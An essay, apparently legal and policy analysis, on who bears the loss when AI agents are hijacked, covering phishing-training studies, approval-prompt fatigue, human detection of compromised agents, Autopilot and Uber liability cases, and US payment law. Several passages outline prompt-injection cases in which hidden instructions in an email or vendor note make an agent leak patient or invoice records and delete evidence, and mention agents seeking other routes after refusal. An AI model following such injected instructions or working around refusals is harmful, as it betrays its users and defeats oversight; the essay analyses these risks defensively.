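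Even with a control group, it is hard to tell how being caught by a simulated phishing email affects a person's later behavior. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, examined records of 19,341 university employees over 17 simulated campaigns. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not. Either some people are always more likely to click, perhaps because of their jobs, or clicking and seeing the training page changes what they do next. Simply comparing the two groups cannot separate these explanations, because only people who click get trained.

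Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click followed by its training page raises the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The lower figure comes from a model that removes stable differences between people. The higher one comes from a model that also corrects for the effect of earlier clicks on later training, but may leave some of those differences in. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects stable differences between people. The lower figure supports this, but with the higher one, more than half of the association between one click and the next would remain after adjustment.

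Neither figure suggests that the experience made people safer. But everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the records cannot show whether they would have done even worse without it. The design of the page also seemed to matter, because the increase almost disappeared when the page explained the emotions or mental shortcuts the email had exploited and told people how to report such messages.

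### Blaming the person who clicked

If the bookkeeper who approved the false invoice had taken the firm's annual course a month earlier, that would prove the firm offered instruction, but it would be poor evidence that the bookkeeper could have recognised this email. In the San Diego results, people who had just taken the course clicked about as often as people who were overdue for it. This weakens any argument the mail-filtering company might make that a trained employee had no excuse.

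A click is also weak evidence of carelessness, since 56% of the San Diego staff clicked at least once in eight months. A court can find that a common habit is careless, but it would be odd to conclude that a single click puts more than half of a medical centre's employees below the standard expected of ordinary people.

On any single email, though, most people did not click. Someone who falls for a message that fools 2% of colleagues is easier to fault than someone who falls for one that fools 31%. Rozema and Davis had security staff grade each simulated email on the Phish Scale, a method from the US standards agency NIST that considers how many warning signs an email contains and how well it fits the recipient's work. Click rates rose from 7.0% on easy emails to 15.0% on hard ones. In court, an expert witness could grade the bookkeeper's email the same way, although the grade could not settle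 whether the bookkeeper was careless.

The filtering company might reply that the bookkeeper knew what to look for and failed to look. Lain and colleagues' 2024 study gives this some support, concluding that falling for phishing has more to do with attention than with knowledge. A lapse of attention can be negligent, as when a driver looks away from the road. But these lapses are regular enough to be foreseeable, since about a tenth of the staff clicked in a typical San Diego test. That makes it even harder for the filtering company to call the click a superseding cause.

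Hydari and colleagues argue that a list of repeat clickers mainly identifies people who are persistently at risk, and who may need technical protection or a change in how they work more than another course. An employer that kept such a list and responded only with more courses would have a weak case for blaming someone on it.

Users can still be at fault, and someone who ignores a specific warning has a weaker excuse, because such warnings seem to work. In the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues also tested a banner telling recipients that an email looked suspicious. Staff who saw no banner clicked 3,964 times, while equally large groups who saw a short or a detailed banner clicked 1,427 and 1,289 times, about two-thirds fewer. But the company put these banners only on its simulated emails, so some staff may have learned that a banner meant a test. Banners on ordinary mail might work less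 well, especially once people got used to them.

The bookkeeper's more serious mistake was probably paying without phoning the supplier. Following a rule to phone before changing bank details takes no skill at spotting fakes, and none of these trials tested such a rule. Where the law protects fraud victims unless they were grossly negligent, a click alone would be an even weaker reason to refuse compensation.

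### Training people who use agents

These trials all measure what people do with emails they receive themselves, so they provide no direct evidence about agents. Even without a trial, we can tell that teaching the clinic's staff to spot suspicious emails could not have prevented the leak of patient records, because nobody looked at the email before the agent acted on it.

Agents also undermine one of the more hopeful findings about staff, that they are good at reporting phishing. In the 15-month trial, about 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign targeted 100 people in a company of 1,000, somebody would very probably report it within that time. Rozema and Davis found that somebody reported the email before anyone clicked in 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group. Early reports give a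 security team time to warn everyone else or delete the message, but the team doesn't get that time if an agent reads the mail before the office opens.

The technical measures that Ho and colleagues recommend in place of training would not have helped the clinic either. Hardware security keys and password managers that work only on the correct website make it harder for a criminal to break into an account with a stolen password, but the clinic's agent was already logged in, so the attacker did not need one.

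Training could still improve the decisions that people continue to make. Somebody at the clinic connected the agent to the patient records and left it able to contact outside addresses. A short course could have taught that person about prompt injection and how to limit what an agent can reach. There is reason to expect this to work better than phishing training, because people make such decisions rarely and usually without a full inbox to get through. A colleague can check the settings afterwards. The person may also not know about the danger, whereas most office workers have heard of phishing. And the clinic would need to train one or two people instead of 60.

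These are reasons to run a trial, but they cannot replace its results. None of the phishing trials measured what people connect to an agent or delegate to it. A suitable experiment would randomly assign half of a group of managers who were about to set up an agent to take the course. The researchers would record which permissions each manager granted, then send a harmless test email to see whether it could make the agent send out a dummy patient record. The email test is needed because a manager might choose settings that look safer but leave another way out for the data. The researchers should also include everyone assigned to the course in the results, even those who skipped it, and check the settings again some months later, when staff may have asked for the agent to do more.

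Even an excellent course could teach managers only about disclosed dangers. Microsoft's customers learned of EchoLeak only after the company had fixed it.

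## What happens when people are left to supervise

One way to guard against an agent doing damage while nobody is deciding anything is an approval prompt, a request that the user confirm an action before the agent takes it. An employer can also assign someone to watch the agent and stop it when it goes wrong. Both measures seem to restore the decision that the law relies on. Whether it is fair to blame someone for that decision depends on how well people supervise machines. Researchers have studied this in cockpits and control rooms for decades, and have recently begun to study it with AI agents.

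### How often users say yes

The best figures come from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code long asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work.

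Most requests are routine, and a careful person would approve them too, so a 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness. To test how people respond to dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

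Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with that classifier, which it calls auto mode. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and a programmer protecting an employer's database might review prompts more carefully. Anthropic also reports that, among sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may prefer to approve commands by hand, so the experiment is better evidence.

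Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% have bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people who have run 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the same study found experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. That may be sensible for a programmer who can see the work, but the clinic's staff see only a morning summary.

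*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect. A user who approves an ordinary-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" permits whatever that script contains. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure. Even refusing a request may not prevent the action, because agents then try to find another way.

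People outside the software industry do somewhat better, at least in a short experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 of them to supervise a simulated agent through a day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of these seven, or 32% excluding a harmless telephone call to the airport that 88% approved. Still, about a third of this group let the agent read private messages that no task required.

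### Whether people notice a hijacked agent

An attacker who controls an agent may also control what it tells the user. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people office tasks to complete with agents that the researchers had hijacked. In one task, a malicious email made a mail agent send out private information and then delete the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. Among those who had seen only a general notice at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% could describe the attack.

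When the agent produced something suspicious, a pop-up alert that people had to acknowledge raised these figures to 25% and 17.2%. The alert helped most where checking was easy, as with the format of a letter. In the email task, the share who noticed anything rose only from 9.3% to 15%. The alerts also often increased trust in the agent among people who missed the attack. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety".

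The exact gains are uncertain because Li and colleagues give two conflicting sets of group sizes. They also had no comparison group using honest agents, so some people who reported something odd may have been reacting to ordinary AI mistakes, which would make true detection even rarer. Their claim that technical experts do worse than other users has weaker support. Under the basic notice, 6.8% of the experts noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

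People also miss faults that no attacker has planted. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Someone who has approved 500 good requests has a sound reason to expect the next one to be good, and checking it carefully will almost always be a waste of time. As an agent becomes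 more reliable, this reason gets stronger, and people are likely to get worse at catching its rare failures.

Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had each participant complete eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent, on web pages designed to manipulate visitors. According to the summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), overseeing an agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. The same paper cites *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also gave them more false confidence.

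### Every step, or only the serious ones

The usual answer to approval fatigue is to ask less often and save prompts for actions that are hard to undo. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), a study of about 25 million browser warnings by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, provides some support for this. Users clicked through only about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, which often appear on harmless sites. People can evidently take a warning seriously if it usually signals a real danger.

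A browser warning appears only when the browser suspects a problem. An approval prompt that appears for every payment, suspicious or not, can become routine even if it is fairly rare.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem. Testers who had seen few prompts caught more than three times as many dangerous commands as those who had seen 50 or more, but even they approved about five out of six. The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but it doesn't measure security. Programmers may reject a plan because they would prefer to build the software differently.

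In Yan's experiment, one group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent did ask about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time. Overall, the share of such actions that this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that reviewed every action by hand.

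Selection can explain some of the 67%, because people who had chosen "never" for a category stopped getting prompts about it, so the remaining prompts went to more permissive people. Selection cannot explain the overall result, since Yan counted automatic refusals as blocked actions. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who answer fewer questions will think harder about each one.

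The content of approval prompts may matter more than their number. Hossain and colleagues give an example close to the clinic's. A user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note cause the agent to copy the full invoice records into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a careful user could approve the request with no way of knowing that it breaks the original instruction.

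The researchers compared four kinds of prompt, each with 20 volunteers who judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests. People shown a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and also adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. The fourth prompt used the same facts as the log but joined them into a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and approvals fell to 24%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it was small enough to be due to chance.

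The following table sets these results beside the other two experiments on approval.

| Experiment | People approving | Bad requests | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: coding commands | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 86% |
| Yan: approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 40% |
| Hossain and colleagues: short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 55% |
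| Hossain and colleagues: stated consequence | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 24% |

The three experiments used different tasks, so their percentages are not strictly comparable. But in two of them, a third or more of the requests were bad, and people who meet that many problems have good reason to stay alert. If the clinic's assistant asked for approval 50 times a working day, it would make about 12,500 requests a year, and perhaps one would come from an attacker. Anthropic's testers faced conditions closer to the clinic's, but their task was still much easier.

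Better prompts also take longer to answer. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the stated consequence. At 50 requests a day, the clinic would spend about 28 minutes a day answering prompts that state the consequence. If the assistant asked only about payments and unfamiliar recipients, perhaps twice a day, this would fall to about a minute.

This kind of prompt suits the false $90,000 invoice well, because a payment is a distinct act and the screen could state that the account number came from today's email and differs from the one on file. The stolen patient records are harder to protect this way. If the data leaves in a web request, as it did in EchoLeak, the software may not treat the request as an action that needs approval, so nobody receives a prompt. The prompt also needs a source for its facts. In Hossain's design, separate software records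 what the agent does and never relies on the agent's own report. It detected 89% of the violations in a test, and a violation it misses would not appear on the reviewer's screen.

Anthropic is moving away from asking users for approval. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode, in which a classifier makes the decision instead, would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps for individuals and small teams. The classifier has done well in tests that Anthropic commissioned. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded, although Apollo Research, using attacks built to defeat the classifier, still got 7% past it after improvements. Anthropic continues to recommend human review for high-stakes changes to working systems. When a classifier makes the decision, the user has approved nothing, so an argument about fault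 has to focus on the company that built the classifier and whoever chose to rely on it.

### The moral crumple zone

When a system still asks for approval, its vendor can blame a failure on the person who clicked "approve". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure despite having had only limited control over it, and this protects the reputation of the machine and its maker.

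One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, even if the valve stayed open, and the operators assumed it had closed. Elish argues that public accounts put too much weight on the operators' mistakes and too little on the plant's design. An approval prompt has the same defect as that light if it shows a command but not the command's effect.

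Another example is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They misread the situation and the plane crashed, killing all 228 people aboard. Automation had left the pilots responsible for the hardest moments but with less practice in the skills they needed. Something similar could happen at a clinic where nobody has handled the mail for a year and the assistant then asks whether a supplier's request looks right.

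The crumple zone idea is easy to overuse. It does not apply to a person who had real control and used it badly, and companies are sometimes held responsible even when a human is at fault. Car cases are a useful guide to how courts treat supervisors, because drivers have been supervising automated systems, and ending up in court, for longer than users of AI agents have.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot along a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

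The parties agreed on most of the facts before trial, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets them out. McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, that he, not the car, was responsible for stopping at signs, and that nothing had kept him from avoiding the crash. He had also pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45-mile-per-hour limit for that road. About a minute before the crash, a dashboard message warned that the car would not brake for him.

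There was also considerable evidence against Tesla. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car did not sound an alarm or brake. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and similar roads, but Tesla let drivers use it elsewhere. Tesla's own expert admitted that the company could have restricted its use. After a fatal crash in 2016, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had recommended that carmakers impose such limits and find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention.

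In three months of ownership, McGee had set off 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. Its system judged attention by the pressure of a driver's hands on the steering wheel. McGee's hands were on the wheel in the last 20 seconds, but this was as weak a sign of attention as a click on "approve" was in Anthropic's experiment. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings argued that a camera monitoring his face would have worked better.

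In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the award against Tesla to about $243 million. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

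Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, holding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt safety features that are not industry standard. The attorneys general of the three states want the court to reverse the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based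 on Tesla's share of the compensation, the cap would be about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

McGee is not a good example of a moral crumple zone, because he could see the road, had a brake pedal, and had sped the car up himself. The jury blamed him for that, but did not accept that his mistake excused Tesla. Given its own records, Tesla should have expected exactly this kind of inattention.

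A driver who sues usually has a harder time than a bystander. The Marquette Law School Faculty Blog's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. Under California's rule, the same driver would recover 33% of the loss. The same blog's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on Tesla.

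Tesla sometimes settles rather than argue to a jury that the driver ignored its warnings. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in 2023 when his Model S hit a stationary fire truck in California with Autopilot engaged. When his family sued, Tesla replied that he had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. The judge had already ruled that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading" when Tesla settled before trial, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

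If an employee of the clinic carelessly approved the message that leaked the records, a patient suing the vendor would be in roughly the same position as Benavides Leon's family. The clinic, if it sued for its own losses, would be closer to the position of a Tesla driver.

### The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez

In March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was the safety operator in a self-driving test car that Uber was running in Tempe, Arizona. Her job was to supervise the car from behind the wheel, watching the road and taking over if the system failed. One night the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Police found that a television show had been streaming on Vasquez's phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it.

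The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, partly because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, and had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing factors.

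In 2019 a county prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The Vasquez case comes closer to what Elish describes, though not perfectly. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so Vasquez had some control over the outcome. But she had no say over the software, the disabled automatic braking or the decision to have her work alone. Her job was to stay alert through hours in which nothing happened, a task people are known to do badly. Uber chose those conditions, settled with Herzberg's family, and was not prosecuted.

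The two cases also differ legally. A civil jury can divide responsibility for a loss by percentage, so blaming one party need not excuse another. A criminal court decides only whether the defendant is guilty. If prosecutors charge only the operator, her conviction can look like a judgment about the whole accident. An employee disciplined after approving an agent's request is in a similar position, because the employer decides whose conduct to examine.

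### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has settled part of this question in advance. The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. The vehicle must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives.

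While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives. If it runs a red light, the person is not held responsible for failing to watch. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as insuring the vehicle, and must be fit to take over. When the car needs a human, it must issue a "transition demand" that the person can notice, with enough time to get ready. The immunity ends when that time runs out. The Act also restricts marketing that could mislead people into thinking a car drives itself.

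The government is bringing the Act into force in stages. In June 2025 it announced that commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses could begin in spring 2026, with full implementation in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, people in private cars cannot yet rely on the immunity. An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation and has been in force since 2021. If a car listed as automated causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault.

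The British approach avoids the worst feature of the Vasquez case, a legal duty to watch under conditions that made watching difficult. It can do this because somebody tests the car before the person may look away, and a named company accepts responsibility. An AI agent has no equivalent test or responsible party. Telling the clinic's staff that they need not supervise the assistant would protect them from blame, but it would not settle who should pay the patients.

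### How far the comparison holds

McGee could have avoided the crash by looking up, since his view was clear for 1,000 feet and any licensed driver knows what a stop sign means. The clinic's receptionist could watch the screen all morning without seeing the instructions hidden in an email or the web request that sent the records out. In this respect, people supervising agents have a stronger excuse than drivers do.

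Unlike a car at 62 miles per hour, an agent can usually wait while a person thinks. The clinic can hold payment of a $90,000 invoice until someone has phoned the supplier, and little is lost if that takes until the afternoon. An approval prompt could therefore give people a much better chance to intervene than any dashboard alarm, if it appears before the harmful step and states what matters. The British rule for transition demands suggests a reasonable standard, since it makes the person responsible only after fair notice and enough time to respond.

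Tesla and the vendor of an AI agent are most alike in what they can know about their users. Tesla had a record of McGee's 23 strikeouts and let him carry on. An agent vendor may similarly be able to see that a customer approves every request, or approves them faster than anyone could read them. Anthropic's figures also make it difficult for a vendor of coding agents to argue that it couldn't have expected a user to approve something dangerous, and that the approval was therefore a superseding cause.

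The prompt determines how much a careless approval should reduce what the user recovers. If the screen had shown that the assistant was about to send 4,000 patient records to an address the clinic had never used, an employee who approved it would be much like McGee. If it had shown only a request to send report.csv, the employee would be closer to the operators at Three Mile Island, who trusted a light that could not show whether the valve had closed.

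## Who bears the loss when someone is tricked into paying or disclosing

A clinic that loses $90,000 to a false invoice can try to avoid bearing the loss in three ways, even if the criminal is never caught. It can ask its bank for a refund or claim on its insurance. If it owed a supplier the money and a criminal sent it the wrong account number, it can also refuse to pay the supplier again. Courts and regulators already have rules for all three because criminals used this kind of fraud on bookkeepers before automated agents handled payments.

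Most payment rules distinguish unauthorised payments from authorised ones. If a thief uses a stolen card, the account holder did not authorise the payment, and the bank usually bears most of the loss. If the thief persuades the account holder to send the money, the payment is authorised, and the account holder usually bears the loss. A payment by a hijacked agent is hard to classify because the account holder deliberately gave the agent access but neither chose the payment nor was tricked into making it.

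### Consumers in the United States

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It would not help the clinic, which has a business account, but it would apply if a personal agent paid a false invoice from a household account. BankersOnline's *Electronic Fund Transfers (Regulation E)* reproduces the definition of an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that gives the consumer no benefit.

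The eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits a consumer's losses to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it, and to $500 if they report it later. There is no limit on transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first unauthorised one, if the bank proves that an earlier report would have prevented them. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives the example of a thief who takes $100 and $600 in January and another $400 in April, after the 60 days have passed. A consumer who knew of the theft from the start but reported it only in April bears $900 of the $1,100.

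Carelessness does not raise these limits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official comment on the regulation, *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, gives the example of someone who writes a PIN on a debit card and still has the same protection as anyone else. The only conduct that affects liability is how quickly the consumer reports the problem, and people can still report a problem when an agent has made the payment.

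Consumers have much less protection if they make the transfer themselves. If a caller pretends to be from the bank, persuades someone to read out a security code and uses it to move money, the transfer is unauthorised. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) notes that the CFPB's official comments on Regulation E protect people whose access details a criminal obtained by fraud, although the regulation's plain wording might suggest otherwise because the victim handed over the code. If the same caller persuades the victim to send the money, the payment falls outside the definition of an unauthorised transfer because the victim initiated it.

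The CFPB once pressed payment companies to do more about scams. In December 2024 it sued the operator of the payment network Zelle and three large banks over an estimated $870 million in consumer losses, according to Rust's *Statement for the Record* (2026). The next month it ordered Block, which owns Cash App, to pay consumers $175 million, partly for failing to investigate unauthorised transactions properly. Rust, who works for a consumer group, contrasts these actions with the bureau's later change of course.

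### When a consumer gives an agent access

Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives a family member or co-worker a card and permission to use it is fully liable if that person spends more than agreed. The consumer stays liable until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. This rule was written with relatives and colleagues in mind, but it could be the one that hurts users of agents most.

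Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same principle to software. The law firm regards the question as largely settled between users and banks. In its view, a user who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what that party does with them, unless the user had told the bank to stop accepting that party's orders or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), whose members would benefit from that reading, also warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. In *New Reg E Liability* (2026), however, Lande writes that AI tools could "dramatically increase" banks' liability under the same regulation.

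The comparison with a co-worker works well for an agent that misunderstands its user and books the wrong flight, but less well for one that follows a criminal's hidden instructions. The consumer could argue that the criminal initiated the transfer and never had permission to do anything. Regulation E defines an access device as a "card, code, or other means of access" to an account. An agent logged in to a bank account could fit that definition, and a criminal who took control of it by deception would arguably have obtained it through fraud. On that view, a consumer who reported promptly would lose no more than $50.

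The bank would reply that the criminal never held the credentials and that an agent the consumer chose sent the order. It might add that the consumer gave access to the vendor, which as a company is a legal person even if the software isn't. Both sides have a reasonable case. But being able to end liability by notifying the bank helps the consumer very little here, because the first bad payment may be the first sign that anything is wrong.

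No US authority has settled who bears the loss when an AI agent is involved. Chargeflow (2026), a company that sells tools for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. State of AI, an anonymous website, reports that no court has ruled on whether consumers lose Regulation E's protection by giving an agent access.

Credit cards come under different rules. According to Goodwin's alert *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, republished on Mondaq, a card payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means the cardholder made it look as if the other party had permission, and it arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. However, cardholders can dispute a purchase they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, which could help someone whose agent paid for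 goods that never arrived.

The "zero liability" that card networks often promise customers may not help here. Benton explains that it generally applies to unauthorised debit card transactions, with some exclusions, so the customer still has to show that the agent's payment was unauthorised. American Express has gone further with a product called Agent Purchase Protection, according to State of AI. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, the payment processor Worldpay says that how losses are divided among merchants, card issuers and agent platforms is largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond straightforward fraud.

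Officials have mostly discussed the problem in general terms. In June 2026 Representative Bill Foster asked about the legal position when an agent's payment goes wrong (Bank Policy Institute, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026). Jodie Kelley, who heads a payments industry association, had told Congress in January that many existing principles, including authorisation and consent, apply to agents, the Center for Data Innovation reports. They do, but that doesn't settle whether a user who authorised an agent has authorised a payment that a criminal chose. In September Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said it was not the time for new laws on agents and warned companies not to use agents to escape blame, according to Chargeflow.

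### Businesses and their banks

The clinic's claim against its bank would come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the US states have adopted. Article 4A also covers consumers' wire transfers, although Gygi (2025) argues that Regulation E still protects consumers in the parts of the process other than the wire transfer itself.

A bank can charge a business for any payment order the business authorised. It can also charge for an unauthorised order if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The business can avoid the charge for an unauthorised order only by proving that the order came neither from someone it had trusted with payments nor from someone who got in through its systems or used information from a source it controlled. Whether the business was careless does not affect this exception.

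The clinic has no claim if its bookkeeper is tricked into ordering the payment, because the clinic has then authorised it. If its software agent is tricked instead, the clinic can deny having authorised the payment, but that probably does not help. The agent used the clinic's own credentials, so the order passed the bank's checks, and the criminal worked through software under the clinic's control. The clinic could therefore lose even if it proved that nobody opened the email.

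The clinic's better argument is that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable. To decide this, a court considers the customer's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks use. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a federal appeals court left a title company with a $440,000 loss after criminals got into its account. The company had declined the bank's offer of dual control, which requires a second employee to approve each payment. A clinic that turned down dual control so that its agent could pay bills overnight would have the same problem. If the bank had invited customers to connect agents and offered no second check for large payments to new accounts, the clinic would have a stronger case.

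### Paying the supplier twice

If the clinic really owed the supplier $90,000, the supplier has delivered the goods and received nothing, while the clinic believes it has paid. US courts have usually decided such disputes between businesses by asking which side could best have prevented the fraud.

The best-known case is the Sixth Circuit's *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018). One car dealer agreed to buy 20 Ford Explorers from another for about $736,225. A hacker had broken into the email account of the seller's sales manager and set up rules that hid the buyer's messages. The hacker wrote to the buyer from the manager's real address and asked for payment by wire transfer to an account in Texas. The buyer paid in three instalments and collected the cars.

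The trial judge thought both dealers had been careless but ordered the buyer to pay again, because the seller had never received its money. The appeals court reversed and called for a trial on which dealer was in the better position to prevent the fraud. It also wrote that, under the principles it borrowed from the law on forged cheques, the trial court would have to divide the loss by comparative fault. If the seller were 60% to blame, it might bear the whole loss under the better-position test but about $442,000 under comparative fault.

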